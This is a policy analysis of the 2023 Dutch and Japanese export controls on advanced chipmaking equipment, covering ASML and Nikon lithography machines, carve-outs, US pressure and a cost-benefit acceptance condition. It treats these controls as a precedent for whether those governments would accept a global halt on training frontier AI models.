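# Dutch and Japanese acceptance of US chip export controls, and what it predicts about a global AI training halt

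## Chipmaking tools, export controls and the question of cost

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began to require export licences for advanced chipmaking machines that their companies had been selling to China. Both acted after pressure from the United States, which had imposed its own controls on 7 October 2022. Governments rarely restrict one of their leading industries at an ally's request, and these machines make the chips on which developers train and run AI models. The case is therefore an obvious precedent for judging whether the same two governments would accept a global halt on training the most capable AI models, which would probably cost their companies more.

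The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all published their export control rules, but not the understanding they reached in late January 2023. Outsiders know about it from anonymous officials and from analysts who inferred its terms from the public rules. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson did this in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some officials told them that "deal" was too strong a word because details remained open.

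### The machines and who makes them

A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition machines coat the wafer with a very thin film. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern by shining light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching machines cut that pattern into the film underneath, and other machines clean the wafer and polish it flat for the next layer. Inspection machines measure the result and look for defects, so engineers can catch a fault before it spoils thousands of wafers. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times and needs all of these machines to do it.

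No country makes the full set of chipmaking tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated 2024 market shares from toolmakers' revenues. American companies took 61% of sales in deposition and 59% in dry etching, the kind of etching that matters more for advanced chips. Japanese companies took 15% and 29% respectively. Dutch companies led in lithography with 79% of the market, and Japanese companies held 17%. In lithography, China had only a 4% share of the oldest type of machine.

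A handful of companies account for these percentages. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. Japan has Tokyo Electron, which sells machines for deposition, etching and handling the light-sensitive coating, and Nikon, which makes lithography machines. The Netherlands has ASML in lithography and the smaller ASM International in deposition. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, ASML earned $27.5 billion in 2025, about a fifth of a world market of $136.2 billion.

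### Lithography, from newest to oldest

Lithography machines differ mainly in the wavelength of light they use, since shorter wavelengths print finer detail. Chip generations, or "nodes", have names such as 7 nm (nanometres). These are more labels than measurements, but a lower number means a denser and usually more capable chip. The table combines Allen and Benson's ranking of five types of machine with the specifications in ASML's *EUV lithography systems* and *DUV lithography systems*.

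| Type | In commercial use since | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | Late 2010s | The most intricate layers of chips from 7 nm down to 2 nm |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) | Mid-2000s | Most other demanding layers of advanced chips; whole 7 nm chips, at a price |
| Dry argon fluoride DUV | Late 1990s | Detail of about 65 nm: older chips, and easier layers of new ones |
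| Krypton fluoride DUV | Late 1980s | Detail of about 110 nm and somewhat below: older chips and coarse layers |
| I-line | Mid-1980s | The coarsest layers and the simplest chips |

Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government stopped granting licences to export them there in 2019. That left immersion DUV machines, which ASML and Nikon both make, as the best lithography tools a Chinese factory could buy, and they became the main target of the 2023 rules.

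Immersion machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. They cannot print the densest patterns in one pass, but a factory can split a dense pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that this method reaches 7 nm and even 5 nm, but that a 7 nm chip can then need up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine using EUV. Each extra step takes time and can go wrong. So a country without EUV can make fairly advanced chips if it has enough immersion machines and is willing to pay for the waste.

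Chipmakers that use EUV still need the older immersion machines, because even a 3 nm chip uses EUV for only a few critical layers. ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025, so restricting them affects a core part of its business.

### What an export control does

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer. A licence requirement is not in itself a ban, and its effect depends largely on how officials review applications. They may judge each one on its merits, "case by case", or they may apply a "presumption of denial", refusing unless the exporter can show a reason for an exception. Allen and Benson call the second policy a ban in practice. They also noted that the Dutch government might change its review policy without publishing the change, so the text of a Dutch rule may not show how strict it is.

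A government can attach a licence requirement to an item on a list, a named customer, a service such as repair, or the customer's purpose for the item. The US controls general-purpose chipmaking tools by purpose. In 2022, SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store), had some factories producing 14 nm chips and others producing 28 nm chips. Under the US rules, the 28 nm factories could keep buying general-purpose American tools, while licence applications for the same tools at the 14 nm factories faced a presumption of denial. Allied governments have fewer of these options. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by Allen and Isaac Goldston, found that they can generally add items to national lists, but that European Union states have no equivalent of the American list of restricted customers.

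Most of those national lists grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996 to coordinate controls on weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members, 42 by late 2022, agree on a common list, and each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The arrangement makes decisions by consensus and is, by its own description, "not directed against any state or group of states". Both features made it unsuitable for a policy aimed at China, especially after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine and made clear that it would veto changes to the list.

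The existing list also happened to stop just short of the machines in question. It covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or that can print features of 45 nm or less by a standard formula: the wavelength times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nm, and the best have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The formula gives

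193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm,

which is just outside the limit, and it takes no account of printing a layer several times over. EUV fell under the Wassenaar list and immersion DUV did not. A government that wanted to control immersion machines would have to do so on its own authority and take the blame in Beijing for a choice of its own.

Washington can act without its allies' consent by using a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods that a company makes abroad with American technology, software or parts. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote several such rules for particular combinations of goods, customers and destinations. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the bureau extended the method to foreign chipmaking tools. It told exporters to treat a single chip inside such a tool as a warning sign that the rule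 applied, on the ground that chip factories almost everywhere contain American equipment. The bureau generally exempted exports from a list of countries whose governments could control the key tools themselves. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker not covered by such an exemption could need Washington's permission to export a machine built at home.

Backfilling means selling a restricted customer what another country's companies may no longer sell it. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* cites the trade specialist William Reinsch on an earlier case, Project 909, a Chinese chip programme of the 1990s. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive equipment before US regulators had finished discussing American companies' applications. The paper also quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that Chinese customers in 2022 could replace American machines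 with ones from Japanese suppliers for deposition and from Dutch and Japanese suppliers for measurement.

### The American rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences to send China high-performance chips and certain advanced chipmaking tools. It also required them for any item under US jurisdiction going to a factory in China that made advanced chips (16 nm or below for logic, with comparable limits for memory), and for Americans who supported such production. Officials would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories, and would decide case by case for factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries. The rules listed eleven types of tool that, according to Allen and Benson, had no foreign substitute. They judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American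 machines by itself, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. In their view, the rules had just given Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to help by removing their American competitors from a large and growing market. An unnamed US official conceded to Reuters that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The United States also did not control the supply of the most advanced lithography machines. Washington therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to keep their companies from filling the orders American companies had lost, and to restrict exports of their own best lithography machines.

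### What a training halt would be

Training is the computing-heavy process of building an AI model from data, as distinct from running the finished model for users. A training halt would be an international agreement to stop training models above a set level of computing power or capability, for a fixed time or until agreed conditions are met. No such agreement exists, but governments have used thresholds of this sort for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, that would have controlled the export of certain models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

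A halt on AI training could affect the companies that make lithography machines even if its text never mentioned the machines. AI developers buy chips for training, and chip manufacturers expand their factories and buy machines to meet those orders. TechInsights ties the equipment market's 13% growth in 2025 closely to spending on AI infrastructure. If developers had less use for new chips, manufacturers would need fewer new production lines, and toolmakers would get fewer orders. Toolmakers would keep some business, because developers could still buy chips to run existing models, and factories would still need maintenance and spare parts for their existing machines.

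An export control stops a toolmaker from selling to some customers in one country. Allen and Benson thought that, with luck, new subsidised factories in the United States, Europe and Asia might buy enough machines to make up for lost Chinese sales. But a global halt would reduce demand for AI chips in all those places at once, leaving the toolmaker with no other market for its machines.

### The acceptance condition

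A government that receives a request of either kind has to set what it would lose against what it would gain or avoid. In the simplest form, it accepts when

**L + R < V + A + P**

where:

- **L** is the sales its companies would lose, including servicing (maintenance, parts and software support for machines already installed);
- **R** is the damage it expects from retaliation, in the 2023 case by China;
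- **V** is the value it sees in the restriction for its own security;
- **A** is the worth of any assurances, meaning promises or benefits, public or private, that make agreement easier;
- **P** is the penalty it expects if it refuses, such as a foreign direct product rule aimed at its toolmakers.

A hypothetical country expects to lose €3 billion in sales and €1 billion through retaliation if it accepts the request. It values the security benefit at €1.5 billion, the assurances at €0.5 billion and avoiding the penalty for refusing at €1 billion. It refuses, because accepting would cost €4 billion and be worth only €3 billion. An exemption for older machines, called a carve-out, might cut the lost sales to €1.5 billion. The total cost would then be €2.5 billion, and the country would accept. It would also accept the original request if the threatened penalty rose to €2.5 billion, because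 accepting would then be worth €4.5 billion.

A government might accept export controls because a carve-out made its loss small, or because it was threatened. Its acceptance looks the same to an outsider in either case, but the two support different forecasts about a training halt. If a carve-out secured the agreement, there is little reason to think the government would accept a large loss. If a threat did, the forecast depends on whether anyone could make a comparable threat on behalf of a halt, and whether the United States would want to.

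No government appears to have calculated such a sum. The condition is a rough way of sorting evidence. Lost sales show up in company accounts, while the security value is a political judgement that nobody prices in euros. The variables also affect one another. If every supplier country joins, no rival can pick up the forgone sales, which protects a toolmaker's long-term position. Retaliation also becomes harder, as Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade and security official, argued in War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*. She also proposed that Washington exempt allies from its extraterritorial rules once they had adopted similar controls. An ally might call that exemption an assurance or the lifting of a threat, so it can go under A or P, but counting it under both would make agreement look easier than it was.

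## What the 2023 rules restricted and what they left open

The US, Dutch and Japanese governments ended their talks in Washington on Friday 27 January 2023 without announcing a result. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported a deal that day, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to them, the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion DUV machines, Japan would set similar limits on Nikon, and the governments planned no public announcement. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, had said earlier that day that if anything came of the talks, it was "questionable if this will be made very visible".

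Unnamed sources also confirmed to CSIS that the understanding covered advanced lithography machines and barred backfilling. CSIS infers that the parties kept it secret in the hope of making China less inclined to retaliate. Even ASML seems to have known little about the terms. On 28 January, ASML (2023) wrote of "steps" towards an agreement that it understood would cover more than lithography. In February, the company described the terms as confidential and said it expected the governments to need many months to write their rules (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

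Neither ally adopted the American rules unchanged. During the talks, Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, told the newspaper NRC that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one", as van Gerven reported in *Dutch “won’t copy” US export controls, says trade secretary*. Each government wrote its own list of machines, and the two lists differ from each other and from the American one.

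### The Dutch list

On 8 March, Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measure in a letter to parliament, published as Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She promised a licence requirement for "very specific technologies" in which Dutch companies lead, including deposition and "the most advanced" immersion DUV lithography, and called the selection "surgical". She did not define "most advanced". ASML said the same day, in *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), that it had received no definition either. It took the phrase to mean the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and its successors, which it had called "critical immersion" at an investor event the previous November.

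The Dutch regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), appeared in the government gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It lists six kinds of equipment, three for lithography and three for deposition, together with specially designed parts, software and the technology needed to develop, make or use them.

The drafters defined the lithography machines with two tests. The first reuses the Wassenaar limit of 45 nm but changes the constant in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25. For the best immersion machines, with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result drops from about 50 nm to

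193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm,

which is well inside the limit. Dry machines stay outside it. Without water between lens and wafer, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so a dry machine using the same light can never score below about 48 nm. One altered constant therefore separates the two types.

The second test is overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. A machine needs a licence only if its overlay is 1.50 nm or less. Good alignment matters most when a factory without EUV splits a dense pattern over several exposures. The first test alone would have covered ASML's older immersion machines, but the overlay test kept them off the list.

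ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the rule applied to the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. This was exactly the cutoff ASML had already given its investors. Schreinemacher's letter mentions close cooperation with companies in preparing the measure, but nothing published shows whether ASML proposed the cutoff or guessed it correctly.

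In its explanatory note, the ministry forecast only 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards, and estimated the one-off administrative cost to companies at between €188,000 and €334,000. It also described the listed equipment as a small part of the affected companies' product range. That is true by number of products, but the description doesn't show how much revenue those products bring in.

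### The Japanese list

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, presented a draft list of 23 items on 31 March. His ministry (METI) took public comments until late April and issued the final ordinance on 23 May, which took effect on 23 July. METI's official summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), sorts the items by manufacturing step. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on security controls, describes them one by one in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). The table compares them with the Dutch list.

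| Step | Dutch list (6 items) | Japanese list (23 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Immersion machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less; protective covers for EUV pattern plates; machines that make those covers | Immersion machines; the same covers and the machines that make them; machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating for EUV |
| Deposition | Three types: for metals that set a transistor's switching voltage, for crystalline silicon layers, and for insulation in very narrow gaps | Eleven types, including machines for cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium films |
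| Etching | None | Three types, including machines that cut deep, narrow shapes |
| Cleaning | None | Three types |
| Heat treatment | None | One type |
| Inspection | None | One type, for EUV pattern plates |

The Japanese rules list types of machine, not companies, but the main product lines they cover are easy to identify. These are Nikon's immersion lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's most advanced machines for deposition, etching and applying the light-sensitive coating.

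Japan's list covered more types of deposition machines than the American list of October 2022. CISTEC calculated that a single Japanese item covered about 95% or more of the deposition machines on the American list. The other ten Japanese deposition items had no counterpart there. The United States could still stop American companies from selling such machines to an advanced Chinese factory, because its rules also restricted sales based on what the factory made.

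On paper, Japan's draft was stricter than the Dutch regulation on immersion machines too. The English version in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) has the same 45 nm test and constant of 0.25 as the Dutch regulation, but no overlay limit. Nikon would therefore have needed a licence for immersion machines of any accuracy, while ASML needed one only for its more accurate models. In 2024, METI revised the thresholds for seven of the 23 items, including immersion lithography, citing a level playing field (*外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正*, 2024).

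### A licence duty that names no country

Neither the Dutch regulation nor the Japanese ordinance mentions China. The Dutch regulation covers exports to any destination outside the European Union, and the Japanese ordinance covers exports to every country. A Dutch member of parliament asked Schreinemacher why her letter had left China out. In her reply, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2023), she called Dutch policy "country-neutral" and said that officials assess each application on the product, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination. A Chinese destination could therefore still count against an application.

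Asked on 31 March whether Japan had China in mind, Nishimura similarly answered that the measure applied to all regions and that Japan was not aligning itself with the American rules, according to CISTEC. However, the headline of Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) describes the rules as made with exports to China in mind.

The rules named no country for legal as well as diplomatic reasons. Both countries built their export controls on multilateral lists, and the Wassenaar Arrangement disclaims any measure aimed at a particular state. CSIS surveyed allied powers and found that American-style controls on a whole country were largely missing elsewhere. Naming no country may also have made retaliation a little harder to justify, though neither government gave this as a reason.

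Both ministers also insisted that a licence requirement was not a ban. Schreinemacher argued that the risk of misuse differs between transactions even when the goods go to the same country, so officials had to examine each one. Nishimura said that Japan might approve sales where it saw no danger of military use. CSIS cites a July 2023 Reuters report that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. The Dutch government used the same argument a year later, when it widened the requirement (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

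For ASML's newest immersion machines, though, the licence requirement soon became hard to distinguish from a ban. In January 2024 Roger Dassen, the company's finance chief, told investors that it would not get licences to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China that year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). The Dutch government had still been approving shipments in September, and it tightened its licensing policy without changing the text of the regulation.

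### The powers each government had

In her letter, Schreinemacher explained why the Netherlands acted alone. She preferred a multilateral control and said the government would propose one under Wassenaar, but she thought agreement unlikely because Russia could block it. The Netherlands could instead use Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to require licences for unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights. A Dutch decree on strategic goods gives the minister the power to do so by ministerial regulation, so parliament did not have to pass a new law.

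Other EU states could then apply the Dutch list to exports from their own territory. Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so soon, because few had such equipment to export. She also noted that no government had yet used the provision.

In early 2023, CSIS analysts expected the Dutch government to use Article 4 of the same EU regulation, which covers unlisted goods that may end up in programmes for weapons of mass destruction. They suspected that the United States stressed the use of Chinese supercomputers in nuclear weapons research partly to remind the Dutch government of this power. The Dutch government instead chose Article 9, so its control depends on a machine's technical description.

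Japan's route was simpler. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for sensitive goods under Article 48 and for sensitive technology under Article 25. A cabinet order sets out broad categories, and a ministerial ordinance gives the specifications. Since the cabinet order already had a category for chipmaking equipment, METI only had to amend the ordinance. According to Nakagawa and colleagues, the amendment raised the number of listed equipment types from 10 to 33.

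So both governments controlled exports through lists of goods. The United States had also used three other powers, and the table, drawn from CSIS's survey, shows how far the Netherlands and Japan could have used the same ones.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of goods | Yes, and can single out China | Yes, without naming a country | Yes, without naming a country |
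| Lists of customers | Yes, including Chinese chip and AI companies | None, except through EU sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Purpose of the goods | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services | Includes Americans' help in making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |

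Some of these gaps reflect missing law. The Netherlands, for example, could not have put SMIC on a list of restricted customers because it had no such list. Other gaps depended on how governments interpreted the law they had. The US and its allies had similar controls on services that supported weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security decided that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could count as such support, but the allies did not read their own rule that way. CSIS concludes that missing authority explains only part of the difference between American and allied controls, and the services example supports that view.

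### What the companies could still sell

Under the 2023 rules, ASML could still sell its older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, without a Dutch licence. It could also keep selling all its dry lithography systems. In March 2023, ASML told investors that customers making older kinds of chips were "well served" by the older immersion machines. The Dutch government began requiring a licence for the two immersion models in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

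The older immersion machines were the most valuable exception for both China and ASML. Factories can use immersion machines for advanced work at extra cost, and this does not suddenly become possible at the 1.50 nm overlay limit. The Dutch government later accepted this. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024), Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, justified the wider rule on the grounds that older machines were relevant to advanced chips.

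American rules of 17 October 2023 restricted shipments of ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography machines to a small number of advanced factories in China. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, expected "a handful" of factories not to get licences. Chinese factories making older chips could usually still order an NXT:1980i, but the most advanced ones probably could not. For most of a year, only American law restricted these sales to the advanced factories.

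Japanese toolmakers had a different exception, because the new ordinance required no licence for a machine that matched none of its 23 descriptions, even if the buyer was making advanced chips. A Japanese company could still offer SMIC's 14 nm factories unlisted, general-purpose etching or cleaning machines of the kind that American companies could in practice no longer sell them. If the understanding barred backfilling, as CSIS's sources said, the Japanese ordinance enforced that bar only for listed equipment.

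The Dutch rule restricted some servicing. ASML needed a licence to send a specially designed part, controlled software or controlled technology to China for an NXT:2000i or newer machine. Until September 2024, it needed no Dutch licence to send the same things for an NXT:1980i. Japan also controlled software and technology for listed machines.

Neither country copied the American restriction on people. An American engineer needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China even if every machine and part was foreign and uncontrolled, while a Dutch or Japanese engineer needed one only to transfer a listed item or technology. The gap between the Dutch and American rules may have been narrower in practice, because Schreinemacher told parliament that Dutch staff always help to install and run advanced machines and that this work requires export licences. Her answer did not cover older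 machines, and routine work on those remained unrestricted.

**Foreign-owned factories in China.** The evidence for this exemption is weaker. The United States had promised to consider sales to such factories case by case, and soon after October 2022 it gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep buying American tools for their Chinese plants. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, the senior US official for export controls, said that Washington would probably cap the level of technology those plants could reach.

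CSIS inferred that the Netherlands and Japan would likewise treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories differently. The Dutch regulation contains no exemption for foreign-owned factories, and METI's summary mentions none, so the inference depends on how the two governments grant licences. They could approve licences for foreign-owned factories and refuse them for Chinese-owned ones, since Dutch officials consider the end user and Japanese officials consider the risk of military use. ASML and Tokyo Electron could then keep supplying South Korean and Taiwanese plants in China with machines that Chinese-owned factories could not buy.

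Japan's rules let exporters use simplified bulk licences, each covering many shipments, for 42 countries and territories. According to CISTEC, METI started with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removed Russia and Japan itself, and added Taiwan and Singapore. Sales to the world's main centres of advanced chipmaking therefore continued with little extra paperwork. Nishimura said that exports to about 160 other countries, including China, would need individual licences.

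That division had much of the effect that naming China would have had, but Nakagawa and colleagues found that exporters to China could still apply for a narrower bulk licence, for repeat sales to one customer with which they had an ongoing business relationship. They considered METI's willingness to grant such licences crucial for companies, and the published rule does not determine how readily METI would grant them.

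The Netherlands had no comparable list of 42, but sales within the EU needed no licence, and one licence could apparently cover a good deal of trade elsewhere. ASML had to apply for licences to ship the listed machines to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a forecast of about 20 applications a year makes sense only if officials expected a single licence to cover many shipments.

### Deliveries until the end of 2023

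Chinese buyers had months to buy equipment before the rules took effect. Japan's rules started almost four months after they were announced, and the Dutch rules started on 1 September, almost six months after Schreinemacher's letter. A *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, and CSIS describes the purchases as a massive stockpiling effort.

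When the Dutch rule took effect, the government gave ASML licences to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later machines to China for the last four months of 2023. According to China Daily (2023), ASML said this allowed it to honour its existing contracts. *Chinese chip makers can import critical ASML tools until 2024* (Che, 2023) reported that ASML expected these shipments to stop on 1 January. Chinese customers thus had more than eleven months after the understanding in Washington to take delivery of the machines it was supposed to keep from them.

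The period ended early for a few customers. On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had "recently" withdrawn part of a licence for shipping the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. ASML said the withdrawal affected a small number of customers in China and would have no material effect on its results for the year. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) puts the price of the machines at €80 million to €90 million each and cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government acted under American pressure.

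ASML confirmed the withdrawal, but not that explanation. The regulation allows the minister to revoke a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, so the government did not need to accuse ASML or its customers of breaking a rule. The episode suggests that Washington still cared about deliveries in the last weeks of 2023, and that the Dutch government was willing to shorten its own grace period, though it did so only after most of that period had passed.

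### Loopholes or proportionate targeting

Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the US Commerce Department, raised the American objection before a Senate committee in February 2023, before either ally had published its rules. He predicted that the allies would not restrict the activities of their citizens, impose controls on named Chinese companies, or specifically control the production of chipmaking tools in China. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore still "export to China items and services that U.S. competitor companies cannot". He was right about all three gaps. His complaint was partly commercial, because American toolmakers had given up sales that their rivals could keep.

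CSIS also expects companies to find ways around controls that apply only to listed goods. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for certain chemicals going to South Korean chipmakers, and Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. CSIS also points to Chinese shell companies that bought American chips on behalf of the military.

This is more persuasive for parts and smaller machines than for lithography systems. A company cannot easily move ASML's production lines to a subsidiary, and Schreinemacher argued that users cannot simply reinstall such a large and complex machine elsewhere. Her answer does not cover the older machines, which a Chinese factory could buy openly and use to make more advanced chips than the Dutch government intended.

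American lawmakers later tried to close several of the gaps. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in a written answer that the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would press allies to adopt countrywide controls with a presumption of denial and includes proposals to restrict servicing.

The Dutch government defended the same features as good design. The explanatory note to the regulation calls the licence requirement proportionate. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said precise drafting dealt with the most important vulnerabilities without needlessly disrupting the world's chip production. She told parliament that she wanted to spare the supply chain for more common technology, but would consider further measures if exporting that technology proved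 harmful. Nishimura presented Japan's rules as a check on possible military use and said companies expected the effect to be limited.

The Dutch case that the rules were targeted is strong for dry lithography machines, which factories all over the world use for ordinary chips, but weaker for the NXT:1980i. The overlay limit had a technical purpose, but it also left out a machine that could help a Chinese factory make the kind of chip the regulation was meant to prevent. Allowing deliveries until the end of 2023 is the hardest to defend as targeting, because a machine that arrives in December can print the same chips as one that arrives in January. The reasons given for the lead time were commercial. Schreinemacher cited companies' need to adapt, and ASML cited its contracts.

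Some gaps in the 2023 rules are not evidence that the two governments were protecting sales. The Netherlands had no list of restricted customers before Washington asked for anything, so the lack of one in the 2023 rules is weak evidence of how large a loss the Dutch government would have accepted. The government did choose the overlay limit and the year-end licences at the time, and both reduced L, the sales Dutch companies stood to lose. Taking these exceptions into account, ASML said in March, June and September 2023 that it expected no material effect on its outlook for that year or the longer term.

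## US pressure and the governments' own security reasons

Carve-outs reduced what the Netherlands and Japan lost, but both still gave up some sales and risked Chinese retaliation. They may have accepted anyway because of two other terms in the acceptance condition, the penalty they expected for refusing (P) and the value they saw in the restriction for their own security (V). US pressure is easier to trace than the security motive, at least on the Dutch side, because American officials had been lobbying the Dutch government about ASML's machines since 2018.

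### The EUV licence, 2018–2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which news outlets identified as SMIC. People familiar with the American response told Reuters, in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, that American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. US rules let them require a licence for many high-tech goods made abroad if American parts made up more than 25% of the value. The Commerce Department audited the machine, which cost about $150 million, and one source said the American share was below that threshold.

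The remaining option for the US was to persuade the Dutch government. US defence officials met Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Rutte to block the sale when he visited the Netherlands in June. On 18 July, during Rutte's visit to the White House, the deputy national security adviser raised the sale again, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government issued no new one in the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal.

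The Dutch government did not announce a refusal, and in January 2020 ASML said it was still waiting for an answer to a new application. Rutte's office declined to comment on an individual licence. The US ambassador was more open, according to the headline of DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The pressure is therefore publicly confirmed, but most of the detail comes from unnamed sources.

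*Dutch Dilemma*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, gives a harsher account. An unnamed senior American official told Dutch diplomats that "good allies" did not sell such equipment to China, and that ASML depended on American components whose export to the Netherlands Washington could restrict. If this is accurate, the Dutch government was weighing the sale of one machine against the supply of American parts for all of ASML's machines. It was also giving up little by withholding the EUV licence, since ASML expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 either way.

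The Dutch had considered this sale and approved it, which suggests they were not convinced from the start. The intelligence report may have changed Rutte's mind, which would count as persuasion, but its effect is hard to judge because its contents are secret and he received it alongside US pressure.

### From the October 2022 rules to the White House

American interest in restricting immersion DUV was public well before the 2023 talks. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan move together towards a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion DUV machines to China.

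The Biden administration imposed its October 2022 controls alone, for two reasons according to CSIS. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of new controls, and waiting for allies would have given them time to buy more. The administration also wanted to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs that it refused to bear itself. The second reason mattered to the Dutch. According to CEPA, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had complained that American companies replaced ASML's Chinese sales after 2019.

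The diplomacy went badly at first, if Politico's reporting is right. *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion* (van Gerven, 2023) retells that reporting. American officials first approached the Dutch through a trade and technology council with the European Union, but the EU has no say over its members' national security. They then tried the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Dutch balked at signing anything that singled out China.

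Dutch ministers gave the press and parliament slightly different impressions. In November 2022 Schreinemacher thought it likely that the Netherlands would introduce some controls of its own, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*. On 20 December she and the foreign minister told parliament that no policy change was imminent and that the Netherlands made its own assessment, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma* (2022). The governments reached their understanding 38 days later.

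Biden hosted both prime ministers at the White House in January. He and Fumio Kishida of Japan discussed export controls on China on the 13th, according to *Biden, Kishida held 'very productive' talks on China export controls* (Brunnstrom and Martina, 2023). Business Standard quoted their joint statement as promising to sharpen a "shared edge on economic security". Rutte came on the 17th. In the public part of the meeting, Biden mentioned "the challenges of China" and Rutte talked almost entirely about Ukraine (The White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Rutte of the Netherlands*, 2023). Biden's press secretary confirmed afterwards that the chip controls had come up, according to International Business Times' *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet* (2023).

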